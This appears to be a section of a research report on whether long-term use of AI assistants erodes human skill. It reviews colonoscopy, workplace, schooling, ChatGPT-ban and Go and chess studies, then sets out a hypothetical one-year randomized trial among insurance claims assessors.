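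At least two other teams have studied the same question in colonoscopy. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) was a prospective trial among doctors with different levels of experience. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed one centre that had AI in half its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023, and excluded examinations by novices. Because the other rooms had no AI, researchers could keep measuring unassisted performance during normal work. Isolating the AI's effect would still require a comparison with similar doctors who never used it.

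## Studies of AI in working life and schooling over months and years

The short experiments leave out experienced professionals who use AI in their ordinary work for months. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 such doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel), and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

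In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors continued to do examinations both with and without it. The main outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer. In the three months or so before the software arrived, the doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months or so afterwards, they found one or the other in 145 of the 648 examinations done without AI (22.4%).

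### How certain the Polish decline is

If every examination were independent, the standard error of the six-point fall would be

√(0.284 × 0.716/795 + 0.224 × 0.776/648) = 0.023

which gives a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 1.6 points to a fall of 10.5. But the same 19 doctors carried out all 1,443 examinations, so the design effect matters here too. Lasting differences between doctors mostly cancel out, because each doctor appears in both periods. Differences in how much each doctor changed don't cancel. If the true change varied between doctors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval would run from a fall of about 12.4 points to a rise of 0.3.

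Each doctor did only about 40 examinations in each period, too few to show how much AI's effect varied between doctors. It may have varied a lot, since the detection rate fell by 15.1 percentage points among the five women and 2.9 among the 14 men. The main regression by Budzyń and colleagues allows each doctor a different starting rate but assumes that AI changed everyone's odds of finding an adenoma by the same proportion, so its confidence interval is probably too narrow.

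The fall also varied between centres:

| Centre | Before AI | Without AI, after it arrived | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

An analysis of these four changes alone gives an interval from a fall of 14.2 points to a rise of 1.6. This test is harsh with so few centres, but it is the relevant one if something other than AI changed at whole centres. Without Centre 3, the fall shrinks to 4.5 points, and even the interval that ignores clustering includes zero. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that rates may have fallen furthest at the centres where they started highest because of regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

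### What else could have lowered detection

On days with AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 186 of 734 examinations, or 25.3%. That is lower than the 28.4% they found without AI a few months earlier, although the difference could be due to chance. In a randomized trial, the same software raised detection by about a fifth. A gain of that size would have raised the earlier rate to about 34%. Applied to the 22.4% found on days without AI after the software was introduced, it gives about 27%, which is close to the rate the doctors achieved with AI. So the software may have helped about as much as usual while something else lowered detection on days both with and without AI.

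Deskilling could explain that, if doctors had come to search less carefully whether or not the AI was on. A change in the patients could also explain it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, weeks after the software arrived, and the centres used the freed capacity to see people from their waiting lists. Diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Because the analysis leaves out the first 100 examinations at each centre after AI arrived, most of the later period probably falls after the suspension.

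Adjusting for patients' sex and whether they were over 60 made almost no difference to the estimate. But the reason for the examination was unknown for 35% of patients in the first period and 40% in the second, and people who had been waiting may have had milder problems. Among patients with any adenomas, doctors found an average of 1.91 in the first period and 1.92 in the second, which is also compatible with a change in patients. If doctors had been overlooking more adenomas at random, that average should have fallen somewhat, though the study is too small to rule out such a fall.

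Workload is another possible explanation. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the near doubling of examinations may have left doctors tired or rushed. But those counts cover only diagnostic examinations, and the centres had stopped doing screening ones, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. *COMPUTER-AIDED COLONOSCOPY ALERT FATIGUE AND ITS EFFECT ON ADENOMA DETECTION* also provides some evidence against simple tiredness. At a Montreal hospital, doctors working without AI did as well in their fourth to seventh examinations of the day (40.9%) as in their first three (39.4%). This doesn't rule out tiredness that builds up over a busy winter.

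Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the Polish data don't include withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. Shorter inspections would suggest haste or less effort, while equally long inspections that found fewer adenomas would suggest poorer searching or patients who had fewer to find.

Season could also explain the difference, because the first period fell mostly in autumn and the second mostly in winter. Figures for the same months a year earlier would help to check this, as would figures from nearby centres that hadn't bought the software.

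Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. This is a serious objection to the word "deskilling", because a doctor who is used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen may search less actively on days without the AI, yet still be able to search as well as before.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, propose that doctors may shift their attention from spotting growths to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In a reply printed after the letter, the Polish team describes its own study as hypothesis-generating and says that trials must establish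 whether the effect is genuine. That seems right. The study is fairly good evidence that unassisted detection fell at these centres, but weak evidence that AI was the reason.

### Why studies in Japan and Norway found no decline

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, the three-year study of a Japanese hospital with AI in half its examination rooms, reached a more reassuring conclusion. Taishi Okumura and co-authors compared 2,356 patients examined with AI with 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They tracked doctors' results with a cumulative sum chart, which in its simplest form adds up how far each result is above or below a target. With a target of 25%, an examination that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 and one that doesn't subtracts 0.25, so a doctor who finds adenomas in 30 of 100 patients ends at 5. A falling line would show that a doctor's detection rate had dropped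 below the target.

*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a non-randomized study of 53 doctors. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI arrived kept improving in rooms without it, while those who had started below 25% showed no significant change.

The Polish and Japanese results can both be correct because they cover different periods. Budzyń and colleagues compared the months just before AI was introduced with the months just after. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* mainly followed the trend once AI was in use. If detection dropped in the first weeks and then recovered, the Polish method would show a loss and the Japanese method could show learning. Doctors in the Japanese study could also have improved over the three years for reasons unrelated to AI, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used it.

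The patients in the two kinds of room may have differed too. Henry and East, in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), noticed that doctors found proportionally more advanced growths and cancers in the rooms without AI, and suggested that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. *Reply to Henry and East* reports 72 high-grade growths with AI and 79 without, and 16 cancers with AI and 31 without.

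The percentages in this exchange appear to be shares of all growths found, not of patients. That makes the difference in high-grade growths look bigger than it was, because AI added many small growths to the total. The groups had equal numbers of patients, so the counts of 72 and 79 are practically the same. The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss, because a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. But the cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, and according to the reply, doctors would hardly overlook growths that large, so the patients probably differed in ways the matching missed. If so, the matching can't fully rule out bias in the study's other comparisons either.

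The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the Japanese study the first robust evidence against deskilling, but warns that the research team included developers of the software. It mistakenly attributes the Polish decline especially to less experienced doctors, when all 19 doctors in the Polish study were experienced.

Pedersen and colleagues measured doctors before AI, during its use and after its removal. Between 2021 and 2025, 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

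| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's unassisted rate had changed significantly. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower limit would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the study doesn't rule out a loss of skill. All the doctors also went through the phases in the same order, so ordinary improvement could have hidden any loss, especially among the less experienced.

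Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Norwegian and Polish results differ because researchers measured unassisted performance at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A temporary habit of relying on the software would lower detection while doctors were still using it and fade after they stopped. Researchers could test this by randomizing doctors to use AI or not, then measuring unassisted detection during the period of use and after it ends.

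### How natural experiments work

The missing piece in Poland was a group of similar centres without AI. Suppose detection at such centres had fallen from 28% to 25% when screening stopped. The estimated effect of AI would then be

(22.4 − 28.4) − (25 − 28) = −3 points

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change among people who didn't get AI from the change among those who did. It assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, though they can start at different levels.

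Researchers can apply the logic of a trial to a natural experiment, in which an event outside their control changes who has AI. Natural experiments can cover far more people and much longer periods than trials, and people behave as they normally would. But whatever gave people AI, or took it away, may also have affected their results in other ways.

### When the assistant breaks down

An unexpected outage lets researchers observe how people work without an assistant they have used for months. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, and access to it raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by about 15% on average. During outages, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than before it arrived. This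 gain was larger for agents who had followed its suggestions more closely.

This is some of the best workplace evidence that people can learn from an assistant instead of only relying on it. But the outage analysis measured how long chats took, not whether the agents gave good advice.

Outages also don't happen entirely at random. A fault that disables the assistant may slow other software or bring in a wave of unusual complaints. Agents without the assistant on the same shifts can reveal this, as in these invented figures for average minutes per chat:

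| | Normal hours | During an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Agents who use the assistant | 33 | 36 |
| Agents who never had it | 40 | 42 |

Everyone is slower during the outage. The assistant's users take three minutes longer, but two of those minutes come from the conditions, so being without the assistant adds only one. They are still six minutes faster than the agents who never had it. That gap reflects past use only if the two groups would otherwise have been equally fast, which is why a staggered or randomized rollout matters. An outage of an hour or two, like any test straight after removal, can't show how people would work after a month without help.

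### Students who start using AI at different times

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 secondary students in one Chinese county over 30 months. It used homework and exam results to measure learning, not decision quality. The share of students who reported using AI rose from almost zero in 2022 to about 80% in June 2025. For each student who started using AI, the analysis compares the change in scores since the month before they started with the change among students who said they never used it.

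Six to ten months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and they finished each assignment about 19 minutes faster, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Before they started, their scores had followed almost the same trend as those of students who never used it.

The headline falls on the high-stakes entrance exams, 18% for college and 24% for senior high school, apply only to students who had used AI for at least two years. The average fall among all users was 7%. The long-term users had started by June 2023, when very few students in the county used AI. Doubao, which later became one of the most popular tools there, hadn't launched yet. The largest figures therefore depend on a small and probably unusual group. Most students took each entrance exam only once, so the researchers couldn't check whether the scores of users and non-users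 had been following the same trend before the users started using AI.

Students choose when to start using AI, and their reason for starting may also affect their grades. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes gives the example of a child whose parents leave to work elsewhere, and who might then turn to AI for help and also do worse at school. Strömberg and colleagues answer this kind of objection by noting that only five students in their data had a 20% fall in scores over six months without using AI. Such events are therefore very unlikely to explain the whole effect, and Demombynes agrees, but they could still explain part of it.

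The start dates are a further weakness. Students reported them in a survey in June 2025, after teachers had told them to check when they registered their accounts. If many students had given dates that were too late, their scores should have started falling before those dates, but they didn't. However, the survey came after most of the exam results. A student whose grades had collapsed may have been more willing to admit using AI than one who was still doing well, particularly because teachers sent out the survey. Scores before the start date could be equal even if this happened.

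Spillover seems less of a concern. The scores of students who never used AI were unrelated to the share of their classmates who did. The losses were also about as large on county-wide exams, which individual teachers couldn't make easier for their own classes.

The monthly loss equals 1.4 standard deviations, which Demombynes calls extraordinarily large for education research. It is this large partly because averaging a student's results over seven to nine subjects reduces the spread between students. Measured against the spread within one subject, the loss is about half as large, but still much larger than the 0.2 standard deviations found in the Turkish school experiment. As percentages of the average score, the two results are similar (20% and 17%).

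About 81% of users finished homework faster than the quickest students without AI, which suggests that they were copying answers. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. This comparison isn't randomized, but the two kinds of user had similar earlier grades. The loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in mid-2025, so students or teachers may have been adapting. The direction of the effect is credible because it matches the experiments, but confirming its size will require a study that records AI use as it happens.

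### A sudden ban

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an order against ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and restored it about four weeks later. Individual Italians didn't choose the date, so the ban avoids the main weakness of studying people who choose when to adopt AI. Researchers can compare Italians with people in other countries before, during and after the ban.

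Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Output in Italy fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered, while Italians used tools for getting around internet blocks more. The study measured how much code people produced and did not assess the quality of their decisions.

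Financial analysts would provide a better test of judgment, because researchers can later check each forecast against the company's published earnings. They could compare analysts in Italy with analysts elsewhere who cover the same companies, so that any surprise in a company's earnings would affect both groups. But ChatGPT was only four months old, and many analysts probably didn't rely on it yet. If 10% of them did, and losing it increased their errors by 10%, the average error would rise by only 1%. Few studies could detect such a small increase in four weeks of forecasts, especially if some analysts evaded the block.

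Even a clear result would show only what happens when people lose an AI they have recently started to use. A ban today could have much larger effects because it would affect people who have used AI for years. But as with any sudden withdrawal, those effects would combine the loss of help and the disruption with any earlier loss of skill.

### Go and chess players after the arrival of strong engines

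Board games offer the longest record of unassisted decisions that researchers can score almost objectively. Professional players study with AI but compete without it, and researchers can use a program stronger than any human to score every recorded move. If the program's best move gives a player a 55% chance of winning and the player's own move gives 52%, the player's move lowered the chance of winning by three percentage points.

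Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, scored more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 for quality. Move quality rose significantly after AI overtook the best humans in 2016. Players also made previously unrecorded moves more often, and the quality of these new moves improved.

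*How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, by Choi, Kang and colleagues, examines about 750,000 moves by professional Go players from before and after strong Go programs became publicly available. Players made fewer errors after the programs became available, and their worst errors were less severe. The improvement was greatest early in the game, and younger players improved more than older ones.

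That last result has two explanations. The opening is where a player has the most possibilities to weigh, so better judgment should help there. It is also where players can memorize what the program recommends, because games often begin in similar ways. An invented example shows how much this could matter. The figures are the average points of winning chance lost per move:

| | Before AI | After AI |
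|---|---|---|
| First 50 moves | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Next 100 moves | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Whole game | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Play improves by a fifth overall, but five-sixths of that improvement comes from the opening, where players could improve by memorization alone.

Shin and colleagues estimated that moves players could have copied from the AI accounted for about 40% of the improvement. The rest came from moves that differed from the AI's choice but were still better than before. This suggests that players learned something more general, but memorizing openings could also have improved these later moves. A memorized opening may lead to positions that are easier to play. It may also leave a player almost certain to win, and later moves can then look better because even a poor one barely lowers the chance of winning.

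A cleaner test would give the same unfamiliar positions from the middle of a game to players who had studied with AI for different lengths of time, and have them choose a move without AI. Researchers should score the moves with a program that the players hadn't trained on, because players who imitate one program's style may score well with that program even where its evaluations are wrong.

The Go record has no proper control group, because strong programs became available to nearly everyone within a few years. Chess offers a slightly better comparison, because home chess computers reached different countries at different times, starting in the late 1970s. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, found that these computers helped players who had few strong human opponents to practise with. But training against a computer did not fully replace training against people, because it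 did not teach players to exploit typical human mistakes.

Go and chess are good evidence that people can make better unassisted decisions after years of access to AI. But a professional player uses the program between games, compares its choice with her own, and then has to play alone. A nurse whose assistant advises her on every patient gets much less of that practice. The closest she could come would be to decide each case before seeing the assistant's answer and regularly work a shift without it.

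## A worked design for a one-year trial

None of the studies described so far randomly assigned AI to experienced professionals for a year and then tested their judgment without it. The hypothetical trial below would do both. The company and any figures without a named source are invented.

An insurance company has 60 offices, each with ten claims assessors who decide whether to pay a claim and how much. It plans to give every assessor an AI assistant that reads the claim file and suggests a decision. Insurance suits this kind of trial because experts can re-examine a closed claim and work out what the decision should have been.

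The closest real trial is much smaller. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), eight adjudicators of unemployment claims in Colorado drafted follow-up questions for 200 closed claims, with an AI tool in some weeks and without it in others. All eight called the tool useful, but it saved no meaningful time, and reviewers who didn't know which drafts were written with AI showed no clear preference (p = 0.37).

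Magesh and colleagues compared each adjudicator's assisted and unassisted weeks because adjudicators differed so much. With four people per group and the spread of scores assumed below, a parallel-group trial could have detected only a difference of 20 points or more. But alternating weeks can't show how using the AI affects later unassisted work, since everyone has used it. The insurer therefore needs separate groups and far more people.

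### Who gets the AI, and when

| Offices | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | After the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 early | AI | AI | AI |
| 20 middle | No AI | AI | AI |
| 20 late | No AI | No AI | AI |

The researchers randomize offices instead of individuals because colleagues at neighbouring desks would share the AI's answers. They test everyone before announcing the start dates, so that excitement or disappointment doesn't affect the baseline scores. They then group the offices into threes with similar scores and similar kinds of claim, and randomly assign one office in each group to each start date. Every office uses the same claims software, with the AI panel switched off until that office's start date, because a new screen layout could otherwise make the early offices do better or worse.

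The primary estimand is the difference in unassisted accuracy at month 12 between assessors whose offices got AI at the start and those whose offices don't have it yet. It includes everyone in those offices at the start, whether or not they used the AI. The offices still waiting for AI continue their normal work, which the AI would replace.

A company that cares only about the primary question should drop the middle group. It could then put 30 offices in each of the other groups and detect a loss as small as 2.4 points instead of 2.9. Keeping the middle group lets the company train a third of its offices at a time and gives a rough idea of whether a loss is still growing. If assessors lost 1.5 points after six months of AI use and 3 after twelve, the trial would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference between the early and middle groups.

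Two other additions would make the trial's estimates too imprecise. The staggered stop dates that Wang and Baiocchi propose would remove offices from the main comparison. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) proposes a staggered rollout like the insurer's for teams that use automated checking tools, and suggests randomizing extra training separately to see whether it prevents a loss. If the insurer tested this by giving half of the early offices a weekly morning of practice without AI, each half would contain only ten offices, and the trial could detect a benefit from practice only if it was at least about 4.1 points.

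### The final test and the live decisions

In the final test, each assessor decides 60 closed claims without AI, in a supervised room without phones. The claims come from a pool of 180 that nobody in the trial has worked on, so assessors can't rely on remembered answers. Two auditors decide each claim independently beforehand, and a third settles disagreements. Dropping the disputed claims would save the third auditor's time, but those claims probably take the most judgment.

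The claims must be hard enough to leave the assessors room to improve. *InsClaimBench* (2026) is a set of 3,780 invented insurance claims with reference answers, designed for testing AI models. Four claims experts who tried a sample chose correctly between paying and refusing 97% of the time. If the insurer's assessors did that well, a year with AI could hardly improve their scores. The researchers should try the claims on other assessors first and aim for an average score of about 80%.

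They should also score the amount paid. In *InsClaimBench*, six AI models chose correctly between paying and refusing in 74% to 80% of cases, but got both the choice and the amount right in only 48% to 73%.

A single accuracy score can hide a change in strictness. Gan and Gan recommend a measure from signal detection theory, d′, which separates the ability to tell good cases from bad ones from the readiness to reject:

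d′ = z(share of invalid claims refused) − z(share of valid claims refused)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Suppose one group refuses 80% of invalid claims and 20% of valid ones, which gives a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. Another refuses 90% of invalid claims and 34% of valid ones, which gives 1.28 + 0.41 = 1.69. The two groups are about equally good at telling valid claims from invalid ones, but the second is much harsher to honest customers. The trial keeps accuracy as its primary outcome because it is easier to explain, and also reports d′ and both kinds of error.

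Assessors earn $2 for each correct decision, so low effort is less likely to be mistaken for low skill. That mistake may have occurred in the fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues.

The test takes place on a Tuesday, after two days of compulsory training and a weekend. By then the early and middle offices will have gone four days without AI, but nobody will have decided a customer's claim without the usual help. Some assessors may still miss the AI, so the session starts with a few unscored claims.

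Even a well-paid test shows only what people can do when they try. In Colorado, reviewers compared questions that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial with those the agency had originally sent. They preferred the trial version in 56% of 105 comparisons and the original in 26%. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the participants may have been unusually skilled, had less time pressure or taken more care because they were in a study. The insurer should therefore compare the early offices with the late ones on the same test, and never with old records, because that comparison could make almost any group look improved.

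The second outcome is the accuracy of live decisions, made with AI in the early offices and without it in the late ones. At months 6 and 12, auditors re-decide ten recent claims per assessor. They work from the original evidence and don't see the assessor's notes, because the AI may have helped write those notes. If about 85% of live decisions are right, this is enough audits to detect a difference of about five percentage points at month 12.

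During the year, the company records every use of the assistant, logs visits to other AI tools on work computers, and surveys all assessors anonymously each month about AI use on their own devices. The supplier may update the model, since the primary test doesn't use it, but every office with access must move to the new version on the same day, and the researchers record the date.

### How small an effect the trial could detect

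Each group starts with 200 assessors. If 20% leave or miss the final test, 160 remain, or eight per office. The researchers assume that scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that the intraclass correlation within offices is 0.05, and that baseline and final scores have a correlation of 0.6. The design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.05 = 1.35, and adjusting for baseline scores multiplies the variance by 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The standard error of the difference between two groups is therefore

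√(2 × 10² × 0.64 × 1.35 / 160) = √1.08 = 1.04 points

The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 times that, or 2.9 points. It rises to about 3.0 with a correction for having only 40 offices in the comparison, and to 3.3 if the intraclass correlation is 0.10. These figures apply to the 180 claims in the test. If AI's effect varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 10 points, the minimum detectable effect for similar claims in general is 3.6 points.

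The Polish colonoscopy study is a rough benchmark, although it didn't measure accuracy. The insurer's trial would almost certainly detect a loss of six points, the size of the fall in that study, but would have only about a 34% chance of detecting a loss of 1.6 points, the low end of the study's confidence interval.

The trial can just support an equivalence margin of three percentage points. If AI has no effect on unassisted accuracy, the trial has about a 79% chance of showing that any difference is smaller than that. If outages affect 1% of a million claims a year, a three-point drop in accuracy would mean about 300 more wrong decisions a year.

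All of this assumes that the late offices stay away from AI. Suppose instead that 30% of their assessors use it as much as the early offices do, and that everyone in the early offices uses it. The measured effect is then 70% of the true one:

| | No outside use | 30% of controls use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measured difference if AI use costs 3 points | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Chance of detecting it | 82% | 52% |
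| Smallest true loss with an 80% chance of detection | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Offices per group needed for the original precision | 20 | 41 |

Contamination also makes a harmful tool look safer. If AI use really lowered decision quality by four points, contamination would raise the chance of wrongly declaring the groups equivalent from less than 1% to about 7%. The researchers should therefore accompany any claim of equivalence with a report of how much AI the late offices used.

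### What four different results would justify

The table shows early offices minus late offices in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Test without AI | Live decisions | What the company could say |
|---|---|---|
| −4.5 (−6.5 to −2.5) | +6.0 (2.6 to 9.4) | "Assessors decide better with AI, but a year with it left them worse without it than a year of ordinary work would have." |
| −0.3 (−2.3 to 1.7) | +6.0 (2.6 to 9.4) | "Assessors decide better with AI, and any effect of a year's use on their unassisted accuracy is probably under three points." |
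| −1.5 (−3.5 to 0.5) | +1.0 (−2.4 to 4.4) | "We don't know whether AI improves live decisions, or whether it weakens unassisted ones by an amount that matters." |
| +3.5 (1.5 to 5.5) | +6.0 (2.6 to 9.4) | "Assessors decide better with AI, and a year with it also left them better without it than ordinary work would have." |

The third result is compatible with a loss of 3.5 points, which is outside the margin.

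Even the first result doesn't establish deskilling. As with the trainee loan officers, the early offices may just have improved less than the late ones, so the company would also have to compare the early offices' scores with their baseline scores.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a template for stating a result in full. Applied to the first row, it would read roughly as follows: Among claims assessors at one insurer, assignment to an AI assistant for 12 months lowered accuracy on new claims assessed without AI by 4.5 points (2.5 to 6.5), compared with ordinary work. Extending this result to other insurers, tasks or AI systems would require further evidence.

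### What the trial would cost

Most of the money would pay for assessors' time. If each test takes a day and people leave steadily over the year, the three tests at months 0, 6 and 12 use about 1,620 working days. At $400 a day, that is about $650,000. Payments for correct answers add about $155,000. Preparing 300 test claims and auditing about 10,200 live ones adds roughly $340,000 if auditors cost $60 an hour. The total is about $1.1 million, not counting researchers or software.

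Halving the test to 30 claims would save about 800 working days, but scores would be noisier, and the minimum detectable effect would rise from 2.9 points to about 3.5. Dropping the month-6 test would save 540 days without affecting the primary comparison, but the company would lose its early warning.

The backlog of claims may limit the trial more than the budget does. Magesh and colleagues initially had a commitment of only five weeks, and the number of adjudicators depended on how many the agency could spare from waiting claims. One of the eight adjudicators was promoted partway through and didn't finish.

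### Whether it is fair to make offices wait

Withholding a helpful tool harms customers. Suppose the AI prevents three wrong decisions in every hundred, and each assessor decides 1,500 claims a year. The 200 assessors in the late offices would then make about 9,000 more mistakes that year than they would have with the AI. Some customers would appeal and win, but others would go without money they were owed.

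The reason to make some offices wait is that nobody knows beforehand whether the AI prevents mistakes. The Colorado adjudicators liked their tool, but it didn't measurably improve their work. If the company can train only 20 offices at a time, most offices have to wait anyway, and a lottery is a fair way to choose which. The late offices get the AI as soon as the final test is over.

That argument weakens if the evidence changes during the year. An independent committee should therefore review the audits of live decisions at month 6 and apply a rule set in advance. If the AI is clearly preventing mistakes, the late offices get it early, and the trial keeps its six-month comparison but loses the 12-month one. If the AI is clearly causing mistakes, the company switches it off.

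Testing people without AI could affect those whose cases they decide, and real studies have handled this problem differently. The Colorado trial used closed claims, so no applicant's payment depended on the test, and the claimants' records never left the agency's secure system. Pedersen and colleagues measured doctors on real patients after removing the AI, which is easier to defend while working without AI is still normal practice. The insurer's test uses closed claims, which avoids the problem and is consistent with Trattner's advice on high-stakes work.

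The tests may also reveal errors that are hurting customers now. If many assessors misread the same flood exclusion at month 6, the insurer can't leave the error uncorrected to keep the data clean. Trattner advises against postponing necessary corrections and suggests standardizing them where possible, so the insurer would send the same correction to all 60 offices on the same day.

Assessors need protection as well, because their employer is running the trial. Managers should see only office averages, and nobody's score should affect pay beyond the $2 per correct answer. Assessors should be able to refuse the tests, the logging or both. Each refusal adds to the missing data, but assessors who fear for their jobs have a strong reason to hide their use of AI.

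### What the trial still could not show

The one-year result can't be multiplied by five to estimate a five-year loss, because a loss of 4.5 points might keep growing, level off in the second year or shrink as the company adds practice. Following the same offices for longer wouldn't settle this. The late offices get the AI after month 12, so by the end of year five the trial would be comparing five years of use with four. If the loss levelled off after two years, the two groups would score the same even though both had lost skill.

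The trial also provides little evidence about people who learn the job with AI from their first day, because everyone in the main analysis had already worked without it. If each office hires one new assessor during the year, each group will have about 20, enough to detect only a difference of at least about nine points. Comparing new assessors trained with and without AI would need a separate trial, with recruits from many companies and a test when they start to work alone.

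The result also wouldn't automatically apply to later models. Assessors have fewer reasons to check a model that makes fewer mistakes, so their unassisted skill might fade faster, though they might learn more from a model that explains policy terms better. The company could repeat the final test each year at modest cost, but once every office has the AI, a change in scores could come from the model, the staff or the claims.
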